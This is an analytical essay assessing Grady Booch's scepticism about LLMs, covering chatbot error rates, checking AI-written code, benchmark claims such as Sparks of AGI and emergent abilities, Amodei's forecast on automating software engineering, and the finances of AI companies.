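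Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. All seven products run on LLMs, so their shared architecture can't explain the differences in their error rates. The causes probably include how each product searches the web and which pages it relies on.

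Chatbots also made false statements in a Washington Post test. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district, but that is an omission, not a false statement. A study that Nix (2026) covered for TIME in September, in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, found nearly a third of voting answers "incomplete or outdated". That is a broader standard than the one in the NPR story, so this figure isn't a count of false statements either.

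None of these figures is a general error rate for LLMs. Registration deadlines are arbitrary, they change, and few pages state them. A chatbot will do much better on the boiling point of water. Still, a wrong answer one time in seven is a good reason to check a deadline with the election office. That makes the chatbot an unreliable narrator, but "bullshit" is a poor description of a source that is right six times in seven.

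### The energetic intern

Booch uses these tools himself. In February 2026 he told The Pragmatic Engineer that Claude was his "go to system", mainly because it helps him learn poorly documented code libraries. For example, he admired a website that maps the social networks of Victorian engineers, and its creator sent him the code. It used D3, a JavaScript library for drawing interactive graphics, which Booch had never used. He asked Cursor, a code editor with built-in LLMs, to make the simplest possible version with five nodes, studied the result, and then asked for changes in plain English. He called this a breakthrough, but said it works only for things that people have done "hundreds and hundreds of times before".

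That limit looks too strict. The hosts of Oxide and Friends told Booch about a colleague who had used Claude to write programs in Lua, a language the colleague didn't know. The programs controlled a very obscure part of the ZFS file system, and very few people can have written anything like them before. Booch said he wasn't greatly surprised, because he considers infrastructure software fragile and well suited to this kind of help.

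On the same podcast he compared an LLM to a very energetic intern who "won't shut up, won't go to sleep", and makes mistakes without knowing it. For critical work he keeps an "air gap" between the model and his production code, which real users depend on, meaning that he reads the model's code before he lets it through. The term normally means keeping a computer physically disconnected from any network. He added that this check only protects people with enough experience to recognise bad code, and that other organisations may reasonably accept more risk.

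The comparison with an intern is useful advice on supervision, but it overrates the model in one respect. A good intern will ask why when given a strange instruction. The hosts' colleague had noticed that Claude is "down for whatever", and users of a tool that rarely objects have to question their own instructions.

### Always accurate or good enough

How much checking is enough depends on the consequences of an error. In a Bluesky post of September 2025, Booch distinguished systems whose output must always be accurate and precise from those whose output can be just good enough. The post doesn't mention LLMs, but the distinction fits them well. A program that suggests films can often be wrong without doing much harm. A program that calculates drug doses needs tests, limits on its output and a way to stop safely, and its designers have to plan for these from the start. On Oxide and Friends,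 he made a related distinction between disposable software, which costs almost nothing to replace, and durable software, where mistakes and changes are expensive. He is happy for people to use LLMs freely on disposable software.

A calculation with invented numbers, not Booch's, shows how much checking can improve an LLM's reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an LLM gets each one right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten, each step fails only one time in a thousand, and the task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. To raise that to about 99%, the check would have to catch and correct 99 errors in 100.

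Real errors tend to cluster in the hard steps, so the 37% figure is too pessimistic. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, it may miss the same errors the first copy made. Even with both corrections, an unreliable component can be part of a fairly reliable system. This is an architect's argument against inferring that systems built on LLMs are unreliable because LLMs are.

### Are coding tools like compilers?

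Booch often compares AI coding tools with compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. When Grace Hopper and others developed the first compilers in the 1950s, many programmers insisted that no machine could match their hand-written instructions. They were wrong, and programmers moved up to a higher level of abstraction. Booch expects this to happen again, and uses the comparison to reassure developers who fear that AI will replace them.

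This is plausible as history, but it misdescribes the technology in an important way. A programming language has defined rules, and a compiler has to produce machine code that behaves as those rules require. No such rules define what an English request means. "Sort the customers by name" leaves open whether to use first names or surnames, and where to put "Ångström". The LLM has to choose, and it may choose differently next time. Booch told The Pragmatic Engineer that software engineers already give each other vague instructions in English and get code back. That is true, but it likens the LLM to a human programmer, as the intern comparison does.

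Booch reads an LLM's code before he puts it into production, while hardly any programmers read what a compiler produces. Compilers do have bugs, and the Oxide hosts ended that episode by mentioning one that a colleague had just tracked down. But a compiler bug violates a written rule, so developers can identify it and fix it for everyone, whereas an LLM that misreads a vague request may not have broken any rule.

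### Checking by proof

Formal verification is a stricter check than reading the code. Someone states a property that a program must have, a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that it does, and a small separate program checks every step by fixed rules. Engineers have long had this method but could seldom spare the labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. LLMs could reduce that work by writing the proofs. They already do this in mathematics. OpenAI's model supplied complete Lean proofs for many of its October results, and engineers can also use Lean to verify programs.

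Such a proof doesn't depend on trusting the model. If the model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof, and the model can try again. This is a better air gap than Booch's, because the checker doesn't get tired or need decades of experience. This setup also supports his view that the design around a component matters as much as the component. In August 2025, he talked with Rock the JVM about where formal methods matter.

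People still have to decide which properties to prove, and those properties can be narrow. For example, a proof might establish only that a program can't crash with a memory error. A program that answers voters' questions could have that property and still give them last year's deadline.

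## Benchmarks, claims of general intelligence and the selling of AI

Booch also objects to what AI companies and their admirers say the models can do, or will soon do. In the dialogue that Marcus published, he complained that general intelligence always "seems just around the corner". He appears not to have commented publicly on any particular benchmark, or on two of the best-known research claims about LLMs: Microsoft's "sparks" of general intelligence and the discovery of emergent abilities. Other people made the detailed criticisms of those claims.

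### Sparks of general intelligence

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about OpenAI's new model GPT-4. They had spent six months with an early, unrestricted version, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reported that they concluded GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields including mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and was "a significant step towards AGI".

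WinBuzzer (2023) described a test in which GPT-4 had to say how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall over. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. This is a better test than an ordinary puzzle because few people can have written about such an odd pile, so a good answer is unlikely to be a copy.

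Even if GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the test questions in training, nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out. Marcus objected at the time that the company had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data. A model can succeed by remembering if a test question or a close variant is in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Marcus also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun training on users' experiments, so a puzzle might stop being new once somebody had tried it. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same model, because the public version had been through further training.

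This was a good reason to withhold judgment, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had memorised its answers. The objection is also weaker for later models, since the proof of an open problem can't have been in their training data.

The paper's other weakness was that its target, AGI, has no concrete definition. Columbia Engineering makes this point and adds that the researchers relied on standardised tests such as the bar exam for lawyers. A person who passes that exam can usually also read a contract or notice that a client is confused, but the exam doesn't test those skills directly, and an LLM may pass without them. Marcus asked whether a calculator would also count as an early, incomplete AGI. Booch expressed a similar view, telling him that the term AGI, like "singularity", is often best used for selling books or naming clickbait articles.

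### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues thought the tasks that models still couldn't do in 2022 were prime candidates to emerge next.

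Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. At 99%, it reaches 90%. The model improves smoothly, but a graph of perfect answers stays almost flat and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that is right 0.6% of the time will most likely score zero on 50 questions. The Decoder quotes the paper as naming a shortage of test data among the causes.

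Giving partial credit makes many of the jumps disappear, but it can be too generous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is only one token away from the correct one but wrong by 7,000. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability each model gave the right answer, which can rise gradually. Even then, performance rose sharply only after the model's prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

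Schaeffer and colleagues used the word "mirage" to question how abruptly abilities appear as models get larger, not whether large models have them. A model that gets 90% of its sums right is good at sums, whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually with model size. Their result does weaken the sales pitch that the next, larger model might suddenly acquire almost any ability, because if improvement is smooth, investors can ask to see the trend.

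One of Wei and colleagues' cases is a reason for caution about blaming an LLM's failures on its architecture. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be responsible, which is the kind of diagnosis Booch makes. Google then beat chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. Scale alone was enough to overturn their diagnosis, although this was only one narrow test.

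### What a benchmark score measures

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things, is closer to something Booch has said would impress him. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

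In 2023 Booch told Marcus that it would be "a momentous shift" when an AI could admit that it didn't know how to do something, play with the problem, and keep trying until it got a reasonable result. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small-scale version of this ability. Booch also wanted an AI that could carry its skills into a completely different domain, from a video game to operating a crane in a shipyard or cooking in a kitchen it had never seen. A score on a screen-based game cannot show whether a model could do those things.

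The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the software around the model raised the score by nearly 30 points. An architect like Booch would expect that. Readers can learn little from a score unless the setup is reported with it.

Benchmark scores are also a weaker measure of reliability than they seem. On a pass-or-fail test, 70% might mean that a model always solves the same 70% of tasks, or that it solves each task seven times in ten. An engineer can use the first model by giving it only the tasks it solves, but would have to check all of the second model's work. Benchmark tasks also have a definite end and an agreed score, whereas customers may not know what they want until they have seen a version they don't want. Developers can tune their models to a famous test, so models may improve faster on it than elsewhere. In the autumn when Astra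 reached 70.3%, chatbots still gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in seven questions about voting logistics.

### Seventy years of optimism

Booch calls himself a historian of computing with a "jaded and cynical view of the hyperbolic optimism of our field". He gave Marcus a list of people who had thought they knew how to build a mind. Norbert Wiener expected to do it with analog machinery, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell with formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum with knowledge engineering, or writing down experts' knowledge as rules. Booch said the current generation expects to do it with enough data and graphics chips.

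In the February 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Booch described how two of these booms ended. Marvin Minsky's early neural network machine needed about five vacuum tubes per artificial neuron, and a British report later concluded that the field was spending a lot of money on things that didn't work. In the 1980s companies built expert systems out of if-then rules. Booch says these failed once they had more than a few hundred rules, which isn't quite right. The computer maker DEC used one with thousands of rules to configure customers' orders, but keeping the rules up to date was expensive.

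The pattern is real. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both things happened, but decades later than they predicted. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI began to prove important theorems in large numbers only in 2026. This fits Booch's position rather well, since he thinks a synthetic mind will come in "a few generations".

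The history can't show whether the present boom will disappoint, though. Someone who expects every boom to disappoint will be right until one doesn't, with no way to tell in advance which one that will be. Booch's favourite story is about expert programmers who were sure, when compilers were new, that none could match them, and who were wrong. The history is a good reason to start out sceptical, but the present boom has to be judged by what current systems do.

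Booch's other reason for distrust is the influence of money, which he experienced early on with Watson at IBM. In November 2025 he posted that "any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift", a play on Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Taken literally, the line means that an outsider can't tell an enthusiast from a swindler, and it doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. He was more direct on Oxide and Friends, where he said that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had "vastly overreached". He thinks the media make this worse, because a level-headed forecast "won't get you on Fox News".

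A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Demis Hassabis shows how hard it is to sort forecasts by motive. In an interview that CMSWire published, he said AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, which is a much stricter standard than passing a bar exam. Yet Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he now expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has a commercial interest too, but he hasn't shortened his forecast by adopting an easier definition of AGI.

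### Amodei's "six to twelve months"

Booch's sharpest public clash is over a remark Amodei made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. NE Herald quotes Amodei as beginning "I think… I don't know…" and then saying that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model "doing most, maybe all of what SWEs (software engineers) do end to end". Amodei's larger argument, in A Letter a Day's transcript of a session with Hassabis, is that faster coding, and increasingly faster research, will be the main driver of AI progress, although chip production and training time could slow it.

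Booch was replying to a cruder version of Amodei's claim. The host of The Pragmatic Engineer quoted Amodei to him as saying that software engineering "will be automatable in 12 months", which left out Amodei's "might", "I don't know" and "most, maybe all". But *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) attributes almost the same words to a social media user reacting to Amodei. Three days later, on Oxide and Friends, Booch said Amodei was claiming that software engineering "is dead", which is even further from what Amodei said at Davos.

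Booch called the prediction "utter bullshit", though he accepted that AI would speed up some of the work. His main reason is that software engineers have to balance cost, law, ethics, team size and the limits of physics as well as deal with code. He gave the example of software that tracks a person's location at every moment of the day. Engineers know how to build it, but somebody still has to decide whether they should. He added that the familiar problems coding tools handle well come mostly from web systems, and that computing extends far beyond those.

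The point about judgment is a strong argument against the idea that the profession will vanish, but a weaker one against Amodei's prediction. An engineer who spends most of the week writing and fixing code could lose most of that work to a model and still be needed for difficult decisions, and a company might then want fewer engineers. Booch partly concedes this. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's notes on the interview, he considers the software delivery pipeline, which tests and releases new code, "low hanging fruit" for automation and thinks the people who work on it will need new skills.

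Amodei was already close to right at his own company, at least about code. Fortune (2026) reported in late January that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had submitted 22 code changes on one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. However, he works for the company that sells Claude, and he was still deciding what Claude should do.

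By the summer, software developers were describing a different bottleneck. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, listed the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development. The first was that checking code, not generating it, now holds teams back. Another was that the gap between what executives and engineers expect is a bigger risk than any technical limitation. Both findings fit Booch's critique, although they are practitioners' impressions and not measurements.

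The most useful figure is from Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). This counts against "end to end", especially since the company has every reason to automate and the means to do it. But "steer" could cover a day of careful guidance or a single sentence, so the figure doesn't measure how much human work is left. It also implies that about one change in eight needed no such help.

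DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, which is a problem for Amodei's larger argument. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

Amodei's twelve months end in late January 2027. The "maybe all" looks very unlikely to come true by then. Whether "most" does will depend on whether one counts lines of code or hours of human attention. Booch told Oxide and Friends in February 2026 that Amodei was "demonstrably wrong", but no evidence could have shown that yet.

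### Was AI overhyped?

People who call AI overhyped may mean that the technology doesn't work, that forecasts were too high, or that investors won't get their money back. Booch doesn't distinguish between these claims in his line about grift, though the evidence supports some of them and counts against others.

The technology works well enough for customers to pay for it on a very large scale. Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Businesses seldom keep paying this much for a tool that produces nothing useful, though sales don't prove that a product is reliable.

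Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most were too low. The public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, did worst because they expected too little progress, and AI experts were also too cautious. Todd, who is more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

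The superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue is a short period's sales scaled up to a full year, so companies can inflate it by choosing a good month. Quarterly revenue is harder to inflate this way, and it still exceeds the forecast, since $27 billion in three months is equivalent to $108 billion a year.

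Todd's review partly supports Booch. Company leaders, whom Booch accuses of overreaching, were the only group that was too optimistic. But they were only slightly so, and they missed by less than the superforecasters, who were too pessimistic. The review is strongest on things that are easy to count, such as revenue and test scores. It can't settle whether a model is ready to take over an engineer's responsibilities, and Booch's forecast of a few generations won't be testable for a long time.

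It is much more doubtful that investors will be repaid. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic was far closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. More worryingly, its filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue was still growing by about 47% a quarter, and Anthropic needs much more growth to meet those commitments comfortably.

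Other companies are borrowing to build the data centres. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, and trouble at one firm quickly spreads to the other.

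An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters described investors worrying about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The fall in share prices therefore doesn't settle whether LLMs can reason.

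Booch's history of software includes a precedent for a useful technology whose backers lose their money. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the internet companies of the late 1990s crashed because "economically it just didn't make sense". He also says that software engineering's third golden age began around the same time and continues today.
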